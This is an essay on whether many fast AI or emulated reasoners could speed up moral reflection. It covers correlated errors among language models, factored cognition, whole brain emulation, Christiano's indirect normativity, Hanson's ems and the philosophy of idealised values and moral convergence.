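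By the same mathematics, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people will be wrong about 98% of the time. When almost everyone shares a prejudice, as most free Athenians presumably did about slavery, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose N reasoners make errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. Averaging their answers then reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this many independent answers would:

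effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of reasoners falls from N when r is zero to one when r is one. It can't exceed 1/r, so a million reasoners with a correlation of just 0.1 count as about ten, and adding another billion wouldn't raise the figure above ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of nine independent models with the same individual error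 rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, so using models from several companies wouldn't solve the problem. Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten would count as four to six independent ones. The test treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. That view may sometimes be wrong, but the pattern also held on a test with fixed answers.

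The gap between people and machines is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, any number of models would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

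Voting can also waste knowledge the group has. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A large group of AI philosophers might contain one with the right theory of population and outvote it. The group would need some way to recognise a good argument made by a minority.

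### How alike the models' ideas are

Breadth could still be useful for producing ideas, since one good new objection can change a debate even if nobody else thought of it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how varied models' ideas are by collecting 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with near-identical responses scoring close to one. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

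*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a critique by Stanford researchers, shows that these scores are harder to interpret than they look. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two or three times as often, so the better comparison still shows some sameness. Neither paper has a matched set of human answers.

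Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river metaphor in 80.5% of their own 750 responses about time, but they found many rarer metaphors too, and changing the prompt made responses more varied. Copies of a model used for fast reflection will probably repeat themselves if they all get the same instructions, but giving each one a different starting point should make the group more inventive. It wouldn't necessarily make their errors independent, since two reasoners can begin from different theories and still trust the same faulty intuition.

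The models also tend to agree on moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another's moral verdicts about 91% of the time, and the three best models matched the human majority about 88% of the time. The models' reasons differed from people's more than their verdicts did. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from a small sample, that models from different companies give systematically different weight to values such as loyalty.

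Neither result gives r for ethics. To measure how strongly errors correlate, a researcher has to know which answers are wrong, and people disagree about that on contested moral questions. Two models may agree that factory farming is wrong because it is wrong, or because they learned from many of the same books and their developers trained them to give similar answers. Letting the models debate before they vote doesn't solve this problem, since they may persuade one another to accept the same mistake.

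### Splitting a moral question into pieces

Reasoners could each work on a different part of a question. *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (2025) describes the general method as breaking up a problem, working on the parts at the same time, and combining the results. Voting is the simplest version, in which every reasoner gets the whole problem.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a much more ambitious version called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a limited time to answer it, and may put smaller questions to copies of herself. Each copy has the same limit and may consult further copies. Christiano meant HCH as an idealised picture of what a person could conclude with a great deal of help, and developers might train an AI to imitate it. HCH is an example of factored cognition, the idea that short-lived reasoners who each see a small part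 of a problem could solve it together.

Suppose the question is whether a billion barely happy lives would make the world better. The first reasoner might ask one copy of itself for the best case for totalism, another for the worst objection to it, and a third whether people's intuitions about numbers that large can be trusted. If each reasoner consults ten copies and the questions go down six levels, the tree contains about 1.1 million reasoners. If each spends an hour, the longest chain takes only seven hours. A reasoner can also wait for one answer before deciding what to ask next, which allows deeper arguments but takes longer.

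The scheme works only if each reasoner can write down what the next one needs. This looks promising in mathematics, because the model in Tillman's example kept improving while repeatedly losing most of its notes. Philosophy also depends heavily on writing, and a student today can follow in a week an argument that took its author years. But copies of one person share all her blind spots, so a mistake she is prone to could appear at every level of the tree.

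It is less certain that moral insight can be divided in this way. Three claims are each plausible: adding people with good lives, at no cost to anyone else, doesn't make the world worse; a more equal population with higher total and average welfare is better; and a huge population of barely happy people isn't better than a smaller flourishing one. Any two can be true together, but repeatedly applying the first two contradicts the third. A tree of reasoners should find this conflict easily, because one copy can check all three claims together.

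Someone then has to decide which claim to reject, and it isn't obvious what smaller questions would settle that. The decision may depend on how all of a person's moral judgements fit together, including ones about equality or parenthood that no other copy thought to mention. The philosopher Derek Parfit published the best-known version of this puzzle in 1984 and was still working on it shortly before he died in 2017. A million copies of Parfit with an hour each might have solved it. But if he needed those decades because his view of the whole subject kept changing, no copy would have got very far in an hour.

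## Running human minds faster

Parfit was still working on his puzzle more than 30 years after he published it. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience the same amount of time in about twelve days. A whole brain emulation, which nobody can build yet, could be such a mind if it copied a particular person's brain accurately enough to think and behave as that person would. It could follow one train of thought for decades of subjective time, unlike a crowd of copies with an hour each.

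### Scan, model and computer

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explain in *Whole Brain Emulation* that running a human mind on a computer would require scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a big enough computer. The second step is easy to underestimate, because software has to trace every neuron through an enormous stack of images, find where it meets other neurons, and estimate how strongly each connection works. If a memory depends on the strengths of certain connections, a model that records only which neurons touch could lose that memory.

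The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simulation at ordinary human speed would need about 10^18 operations per second if it is enough to model when each neuron fires, and about 10^22 if the model has to follow electrical activity inside each neuron's branches. Running the simulation a thousand times faster would need a thousand times as many operations per second.

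The speed of light also limits how fast emulations can run. Fitting 10,000 subjective years into four weeks requires a 130,000-fold speed-up. A nerve signal that takes ten milliseconds to cross the brain would then have to cross the computer in 77 nanoseconds, in which time light travels 23 metres. The whole machine would therefore have to fit in a large hall, however much hardware it had. At a thousand times human speed, the distance rises to three kilometres, which is hardly a constraint. Emulations therefore look much better suited to compressing millennia into years than into weeks.

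### From the fly to the human brain

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals. They published one for a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and one for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The same year, a large American project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons.

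A wiring diagram can already support a rough simulation of a brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built one from the wiring diagram of a female fly's brain, using very simple model neurons. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted fairly well which other neurons would respond and set off feeding. But its connection strengths were fixed, so the simulated fly couldn't learn.

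Shiu also co-wrote the first broad review of the field since the 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. An overview of the findings, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), names experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. For animals with under a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, the researchers think a faithful model may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most.

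The human brain has nearly a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost $200 million to $300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes running continuously. Having people correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At the same price per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Better software should make this far cheaper, but the cost would have to fall by a factor of thousands before anyone scanned the brains of a group of philosophers.

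Emulating a moral deliberator also takes more than a map of the brain's connections. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) includes changes in those connections over time among the things a model has to reproduce. A model without them might answer one question just as Parfit would have, and then fail to remember the answer. It could still be very useful for most medical research, but it would be useless for reflection that builds on its own results. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", so advanced AI will probably come first unless it speeds up the neuroscience.

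### Why start with people

Emulations are attractive because they would begin with human values. An emulated nurse would remember being ashamed, looking after patients in pain and changing her mind about her parents. Developers wouldn't have to train any of this into her or wonder whether she was only pretending to care. Someone might reject an AI's verdict on a billion barely happy lives because the AI has never been barely happy, but that objection wouldn't apply to the nurse's verdict.

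The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes scaling up trusted human cognition as one of the hopes for the technology. The main weakness of this idea is that the cognition is only as trustworthy as the person being emulated. People have spite, vanity and loyalty to their own side as well as compassion. Most have never held much power, so their past behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do as a thousand copies thinking a thousand times faster than everyone else.

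Somebody therefore has to decide whom to copy. The most developed scanning methods slice preserved brain tissue, so the first candidates would probably be deceased brain donors, who would be an unrepresentative sample of humanity. Organisers might instead choose distinguished moral philosophers, as an ancient Athenian might have chosen Aristotle. A lottery would be fairer. A random thousand of the people now alive would include around 180 Indians and 40 Americans, and many who had never read any moral philosophy. Some of those selected would refuse, and leaving them out would tilt the group towards people who like the idea of living in a computer.

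Many copies of one person would all share her errors, so adding copies wouldn't make up for selecting too few people. A mixed group would reduce this problem, but its members would still disagree, and the organisers couldn't attribute those disagreements to faulty copying.

### Christiano's simulated person

Paul Christiano wrote the most exact proposal for handing moral questions to a simulated person. It is a form of indirect normativity, which *Indirect normativity* explains as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing the values down. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same aim, but Yudkowsky described it in ordinary language. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted a definition precise enough to put into a program. It works roughly like this:

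1. Someone collects a great deal of data about one person, for example from brain imaging.
2. The programmers define H, a mathematical stand-in for that person, as the simplest model that fits the data. They don't have to find the model, only to say which one they mean.
3. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and specify that H can use it.
4. H takes as long as she likes to work out what is valuable. She can create company and helpers, and eventually minds much wiser than her own.
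5. She finishes by specifying a calculation that produces a single number, U. The calculation can include simulating the AI itself and marking its behaviour.
6. The AI in the real world tries to make U as high as possible.

Nobody ever has to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but would take far too long to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely, and Christiano hoped an AI could also work out a good deal about U. The AI might not know what H would conclude about barely happy lives after a million years, but it could be fairly sure she wouldn't want it to torture anybody. Reflection would then take almost no wall-clock time, because the AI would predict the result without running the process.

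The prediction may be harder than it looks. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, one commenter imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies a file but can't in practice be used to reconstruct it. Unlimited computing power could still recover H from the hash, so the definition would pick out the same person, but an AI with ordinary computers could learn nothing about her from it. Someone replied that the AI could draw on people's existing understanding of one another, or ask them. That helps with questions people can already answer, such as those about torture, but not with questions they would need a million years to settle.

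Other commenters doubted that H would think well in there. One imagined being shut in a box for a hundred years to decide whether to cure someone's cancer, going mad after ten, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that she would have unlimited computing power and would early on make herself a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with. But then one ordinary person would have to found a civilisation while keeping her own values from drifting, which another commenter considered far too hard. She might also become so absorbed in a companion she had created that she never addressed the question. Even if she kept working, her earliest choices about whom to create could influence everything that follows.

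She would also realise that she was part of a thought experiment, because she has an infinitely powerful computer and no such computer exists. Christiano admitted that this would probably change his own view of how much people in thought experiments matter, and it might change hers. If she decided that people may reasonably put themselves first, she could instruct the AI to serve her and her simulated friends, leaving very little for the humans who set up the process.

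Christiano claimed only that this was the first precisely stated goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he never recommended building it. *What is paul-boxing?* separates two ideas. The first is to model a person from her behaviour, which Christiano thought later work had mostly replaced. The second, which he considered more important, is to find out what she values by seeing what she does in a favourable environment. He later came to prefer versions that consult people who live in the real world with AI protecting them, partly because people in a situation as strange as H's might reach bad conclusions. That change seems sensible, but it gives up most of the speed.

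### A civilisation of ghosts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has imagined something similar to examine his own values. He starts with a ghost version of himself that has unlimited patience, can go anywhere in space and time, and can see how events would have turned out if something had been different. The ghost is alone, can't alter its own mind, and isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts it a lot, partly because it is so ordinary, and would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something.

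He then lets the ghost copy itself, talk to any actual or possible person, create new creatures, and try out changes to its own mind while a crowd of copies watches for signs that the experiment is going wrong. It can also build a parliament or a whole civilisation. When it has done as much of this as it wants, it reports back on what it has come to value.

Carlsmith trusts the ghosts less as they become stranger. He would defer to the early ones, but he can't tell whether the later ones have seen something he can't or have turned into somebody else. Different civilisations of ghosts might also disagree. He therefore treats them as advisers and accepts that he has to choose how far to listen. An emulation project would face the same difficulty with real minds. The emulations would be most like us at the start, so their reflection would have the strongest claim to be ours when they had done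 the least thinking.

### What speed and copying would do to people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson forecasts an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work, typically at around a thousand times human speed. Since employers could copy whichever workers they like, he expects most emulations to descend from a very small number of exceptionally productive people, and competition to push emulations' wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Many would be what he calls spurs, copies that are made for a few hours' work and then end or retire.

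Some of Hanson's reasoning about a labour market of emulations would still apply to a long reflection, even if its rules were kinder. He expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so an emulation would have to retire after perhaps a century or two of subjective time. If he is right, a 10,000-year reflection would need 50 to 100 emulations working one after another. Each new one might start from the original scan, and would have to learn from notes what its predecessors had worked out. Hanson's estimate is a guess based on how people age, though nobody has better evidence about a 300-year-old mind.

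Speed would also cut emulations off from everyone else. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute conversation with an ordinary person would take about a week of the emulation's time. If the organisers met weekly to review progress, the emulations would wait 19 years between meetings. They could slow down to talk, but that would slow the reflection too. Over time they would probably take their jokes, friendships and sense of what is obvious from each other. After 500 years of this, the group whose advice we were expected to follow might be about as distant from us as we are from people of the early sixteenth century.

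Organisers could also change the group's values without meaning to. Suppose they regularly make new copies of the emulations that seem to be doing well, and the more agreeable ones get 5% more copies each time. If 1% of the group is agreeable at the start, 57% would be after 100 rounds. With one round every subjective month, 100 rounds would take about three days at a thousand times human speed. The group's opinions could shift this way without anyone being persuaded by an argument. The same thing would happen with confidence, obedience or skill at writing reports the organisers like.

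One safeguard is to copy everyone equally and periodically restore the emulations from their original scans. This would stop the selection and limit the drift, but it would also erase anything the emulations had learned but couldn't write down. If an emulated farmer came to see over 80 years that he had been wrong about animals, restoring him would return him to his old view. To remove drift while keeping moral progress, the organisers would have to distinguish the two, but they started the project because they couldn't do that.

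### The welfare of the deliberators

Carlsmith stipulates that nothing the ghosts do has moral significance, but a real project couldn't assume this. Many philosophers believe that a computer copy of a brain would be conscious if it worked the same way as the original, while others think that consciousness depends on biology. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in a 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation that we should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly.

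On that assumption, 10,000 emulations thinking for 10,000 subjective years each would live 100 million years in total, as much as 1.25 million people who each live to 80. If they were lonely or bored for most of that time, the attempt to find out what is right could be one of the worst things anyone had done. If they enjoyed it, the project might be good even if it never produced an answer.

Consent solves only part of the problem. A woman could agree before her death to be copied, paused when the budget runs short and deleted at the end. Her emulation would remember agreeing, but after 200 years it might feel no more bound by the agreement than most adults feel by a promise they made at age six. The organisers seem to owe it at least the freedom to leave. Over the centuries, however, the reflection would then increasingly be done by emulations that liked the work.

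The short-lived copies, or spurs, are harder to judge. Hanson thinks many emulations would see the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon, since another copy with nearly all the same memories carries on. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person would call it killing. The organisers would have to decide whether it is killing before they made the first spur, even though this is the kind of moral question people wanted the reflection for.

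The problem gets worse if the emulations use simulations of their own. Christiano suggested that H might find companions by simulating worlds like Earth. A commenter on his proposal pointed out that a decent person wouldn't do that, because a realistic copy of human history would include its wars and famines.

### Language models that imitate people

Some people may hope to avoid the neuroscience by having a language model imitate a particular person. This resembles the part of Christiano's proposal that models a person from her behaviour, but it is very different from emulation. An emulation would reproduce the workings of her brain, so it ought to respond as she would even in situations nobody has recorded. An imitation predicts what she would say from what she and many other people have said before. A good test is therefore whether its predictions distinguish her from people like her.

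*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) reports the best-known positive result. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it predict each person's answers to questions from a long-running social survey. The predictions matched people's real answers about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning were 71% as accurate, which suggests that the interviews helped but that much of the accuracy came from knowing these basic traits.

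A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Columbia University built imitations of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the imitations with the real people in 19 new studies. The imitations were about 75% accurate, but a model given only people's demographic details did just as well. The correlation between the imitations' answers and those of the people they imitated was only about 0.2, so the imitations accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If most people answer three or four on a five-point scale, a program that always answers three will seldom be far off, but it can't tell people apart. The imitations were also worse on political questions than on social ones, and matched people with moderate views better than those with strong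 ones.

This is a poor basis for letting imitations stand in for people on moral questions, where people with unusual views may matter most. An abolitionist in 1750 was an outlier, and an imitation that pulled her answers towards her neighbours' would have removed the opinion most worth hearing. The correlation may well rise with better models and longer interviews. But these tests measure what people think now, and a stand-in for someone's reflection would also have to change its answers when she would change her mind, and for the same reasons. Researchers could begin to test this by giving people and their imitations the same arguments over several months and checking whether the imitations that changed their answers were those of the people who changed their minds.

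## Whether careful reflection ends in the same place

Suppose a group of emulated philosophers could finish 10,000 years of thought in ten years. Before acting on their conclusions, people would want to know whether slower reflection would have led to different ones.

Where reflection ends might depend on where it starts. A woman raised as a Jain and a man raised on a cattle ranch could both reflect without making a mistake and still disagree about animals. The outcome might also depend on the order in which people meet the arguments. Totalism implies that a huge population of barely happy people can be better than a smaller, happier one. A student who reads the case for totalism first may grow attached to it and later accept this implication as a surprising truth. If she had met the implication first, she might have taken it as a refutation. Both cases are path dependence. Pace dependence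 would mean that the outcome changed with the speed of reflection alone.

### A sealed city at a thousand times the speed

A thought experiment settles most of the question about pace. A computer simulates a city of 10,000 philosophers, with libraries, cafés, children and weather, and nothing enters or leaves until the program stops. The program computes each state of the whole city from the previous one. The clocks are part of the simulation, so an hour passes for the philosophers when the program has computed an hour's worth of states, however long the computer takes.

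Suppose the program runs twice, once at normal speed and once a thousand times faster. Both runs start in the same state and follow the same rule, so every later state is the same too. If a philosopher in the slow run changes her mind about animals after a conversation in the year 4012, she does so in the fast run after the same conversation. The slow run takes 10,000 years and the fast run takes ten, but they end with identical libraries, and nobody inside could tell which run they were in.

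Using random numbers doesn't make a program's result depend on its speed. If the program takes them from a fixed list, a fast run and a slow run get the same numbers. If it uses physical noise, the two runs may give different results, but so might two runs at the same speed.

The argument only compares the same simulation at two speeds, so it gives no reason to think that the city reasons well. If the philosophers would fall for a mad ideology after 3,000 simulated years, they will do so at either speed. In the fast run, this will happen three years after the start, when the organisers may not have noticed anything wrong.

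Speed can still matter indirectly, for example by changing how much contact a reflection has with the outside. A reflection that lasts 10,000 calendar years is exposed to far more outside news, discoveries and complaints than one that lasts ten. It is also exposed to far more war and propaganda, so the extra contact may not be an improvement.

A fast reflection would probably also involve different reasoners. Over 10,000 years, ordinary people would pass the work down through about 400 generations. A ten-year project would give it to emulations, or to AIs that were never children, and these might reach different conclusions from the 400 generations even if both groups thought at the same speed.

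The simulation may also leave something out. If the programmers treated the city's pigs as scenery, no philosopher could watch one and learn that it suffers.

Finally, people outside the reflection may not be able to follow its reasoning. Even if your wiser self had time to explain the arguments, you might not find them convincing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. This difficulty wouldn't change the philosophers' conclusion, but it would make people less likely to accept it.

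The missing news, the different reasoners and the omitted pigs may do little harm if nearly every path of reflection leads to the same conclusions. If the conclusions depend on the path, any of the three could change them.

A fast enough computer would let organisers test whether careful reflection ends in the same place. They could run the city a hundred times, with different founders or different reading lists, and compare the conclusions. Humanity can't make this comparison itself because it will get only one slow reflection. If all hundred runs agreed, that would be good evidence against path dependence among the variations tried, though the shared conclusion could still be false.

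### Wandering apart

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who reflect to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. After 10 metres the walkers are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. A footnote in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a collection that includes their essay, suggests modelling each person's view as a random walk on a plane.

Suppose two walkers start at the same point and independently take one-metre steps in random directions. Many steps cancel out, so after n steps each walker is typically √n metres from the start. The two are typically √(2n) metres apart, which is 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. In this model, a hundred times more reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

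This is much slower than the picture of the walkers suggests. People who walk in straight lines separate in proportion to how far they go, so the gap between them grows about 16,000-fold between 10 metres and 100 miles. On random walks, it would grow only about 127-fold.

The result is very different if the ground slopes down to a single low point, or attractor, so that each step also takes a walker a little closer to it. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* reports that many AI alignment researchers expect something like this. They say it shouldn't matter who does the job, if they do it correctly, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". The table shows the typical distance between two walkers who start together, depending on how much of the remaining distance to the attractor each step covers.

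| Pull per step | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 m | 141 m |
| 0.1% of the remaining distance | 13.5 m | 31.6 m |
| 5% of the remaining distance | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |

A strong pull keeps the walkers close together however long they walk. A weak pull makes hardly any difference at first but a large one later. Someone who saw only the first 100 steps would struggle to tell a weak pull from none, and human moral philosophy may still be at that stage. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the short walk to argue that present agreement proves little, and the same reasoning applies to present disagreement.

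Moral reflection could also have several possible end points, just as rain that falls on two sides of a mountain ridge can run downhill into different oceans. A small difference in upbringing or reading order might then decide which view a person ends up with. An attractor may also be a bad place to end up. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that some ideas could be so potent that almost anyone who considered them would adopt them and be unable to give them up.

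### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers think that rationality itself would lead people to agree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of herself would want her to do. That version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and her desires are as coherent and unified as she can make them. Smith expects all fully rational people to want the same things for the same circumstances, whatever desires they started with. He says that people who argue about what is right think they are arguing about one question with one answer. He also points out that moral argument helped to end disagreements over slavery and women's rights that once looked as entrenched as ours.

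It is unclear how making people's desires coherent would lead them to the same desires. A man who wants above all to cause suffering might have every fact right and no conflict among his desires, and it is not obvious from Smith's description that he would have to change. David Sobel, another moral philosopher, has argued that Smith gives no good reason to expect convergence. Smith accepts that without convergence, there are no reasons of the kind that morality is supposed to give.

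Peter Railton's 1986 naturalism requires less agreement. Railton treats facts about what is good for someone as ordinary facts about that person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. What is good may differ from person to person, but anyone can be wrong about their own good. For Railton, morality concerns what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally.

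Railton also describes a pressure that could move a whole society towards better norms. If a society ignores a group's interests, the group tends to become discontented and cause trouble, which pushes the society to take those interests into account. The philosophers in the sealed city would feel this pressure only if the neglected groups lived there too and were free to protest. The pressure also doesn't help those who can't organise. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day.

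Sobel raised a different problem in 1994. To judge between two lives, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but not knowing about the alternatives is part of what some lives are like. A woman who has grown up in a closed religious community may find it satisfying in a way that nobody who also remembered life as a rock musician could. A single mind may be unable to hold both kinds of knowledge at once. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that anyone who could take in so much would be very different from the person she was supposed to advise, and that person might have no reason to accept her authority.

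David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise people's attitudes. If you want to know the time, you ask someone with an accurate watch, because the watch tracks a fact that doesn't depend on its owner. A realist can defend idealised deliberation in the same way, as the best means of tracking the moral truth. An antirealist can't, and needs some other reason to prefer the attitudes of a calm, informed person to those of a confused or angry one.

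Sobel replied in 2009 that information lets people respond to things as they really are. If I want to drink what is in my glass because I think it is gin, but it is petrol, I don't really want what is in the glass. This seems a good reason to correct factual mistakes. It is a weaker reason to make the ideal self calm, imaginative or fond of simple theories, and those choices could affect the conclusions the ideal self reaches.

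### More than one ideal self

These problems led Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, to doubt that his ideal self could settle what he ought to value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This self's favourite world is full of patterns of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines, and it can't explain their appeal except by saying that the patterns are a bit like happiness. It warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same changes but, as with his later ghosts, he can't tell whether his agreement would be insight.

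The same doubt arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to him. He would call the book brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards. Whether egoism or altruism is right for him may depend on whether his ideal self has read it.

There are at least three ways to choose between the possible ideal selves, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each. The altruist could say that the right ideal self is the one who knows everything, but a self who knew every fact would still have to decide how much weight to give an elegant theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition. He could use whichever way of reflecting he favours now, but he may be torn about that too, or favour one that leads to a result he would hate. Or he could use the way of reflecting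 his ideal self would favour, but that is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, since a man brainwashed into making paperclips will probably approve of what was done to him.

On some views, an ideal self determines what a person ought to do. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that these views produce too many ideal selves to give a definite answer. He thinks they can solve this problem by assessing all the selves' options from one perspective.

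Carlsmith thinks a person can settle on one ideal self only by choosing it. The candidates, like the ghosts he imagines, can only advise. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend can refuse to listen to that self. Even if every way of idealising the friend led to the same person, he would still have to decide how to respond to that fact.

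Reflection is still useful for ruling things out. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly confident that those would be mistakes. People running a fast reflection could likewise rule out whatever nearly all the versions reject. But where the versions disagree, somebody has to choose which to follow. That choice partly determines the answer, so the organisers couldn't leave it to the engineers as a technical detail.

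### The argument against convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether convergence could be enough to give humanity a "mostly-great future", one at least half as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Only a narrow range of futures would be that good.
2. Humanity would probably miss so narrow a target by accident. To hit it through convergence, most people with power would have to arrive at almost exactly the right moral view and want to act on it.
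3. If moral realism is true, the right view is probably very strange, so people might not act on it even if they knew what it was.
4. If antirealism is true, there is no independent truth to draw people together, and their own attitudes leave too much open for them to end up with the same precise view.
5. Convergence of the kind required is therefore unlikely either way.

The first premise matters a lot. Someone who mainly wants her family and friends to live well, and nothing terrible to happen elsewhere, would consider a huge range of futures nearly perfect. She could get what she wants even if no one else agreed with her. A totalist who wants every galaxy to contain as much happiness as possible is much harder to satisfy.

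The third premise depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe stealing is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to steal. In that case, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests, as they sometimes avoid being lectured about charity. Others hold that a person can believe stealing is wrong and not care. Then everyone might accept the right moral view and still act as before, as many people do who believe they ought to give more to charity. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good overall, expect reflection not to change their minds, or find their more reflective selves undesirably alien.

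To support the fourth premise, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so agree that only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters. The two would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences no human has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare agreeing on all of this to two people picking the same needle from an astronomical haystack. They call such open questions "free parameters". Anyone who also values knowledge or beauty has more of them to settle, and the choice of how to reflect adds still more.

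People already agree about a lot, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this only weak reassurance that careful reflection would lead them to the same views. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can favour both while having very different goals. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation that plural marriage should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. And since people have done so little moral reflection, their agreement may only show that their views haven't had much chance to diverge.

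### What might hold people together

One commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects more agreement, arguing that human brains are very similar and that people have already converged a lot on morality. The commenter expects people to agree about whether to enslave anyone, but to agree less about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and thinks they can live differently where they disagree.

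This reply works best for prohibitions. People can agree to rule out slavery and torturing cats without agreeing on the ideal life or knowing what to do with a galaxy. The reply works less well if the first premise is right and small differences in what people pursue would lose most of the possible value. Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people's wishes fulfilled too. MacAskill accepts that this would help, but compares their expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

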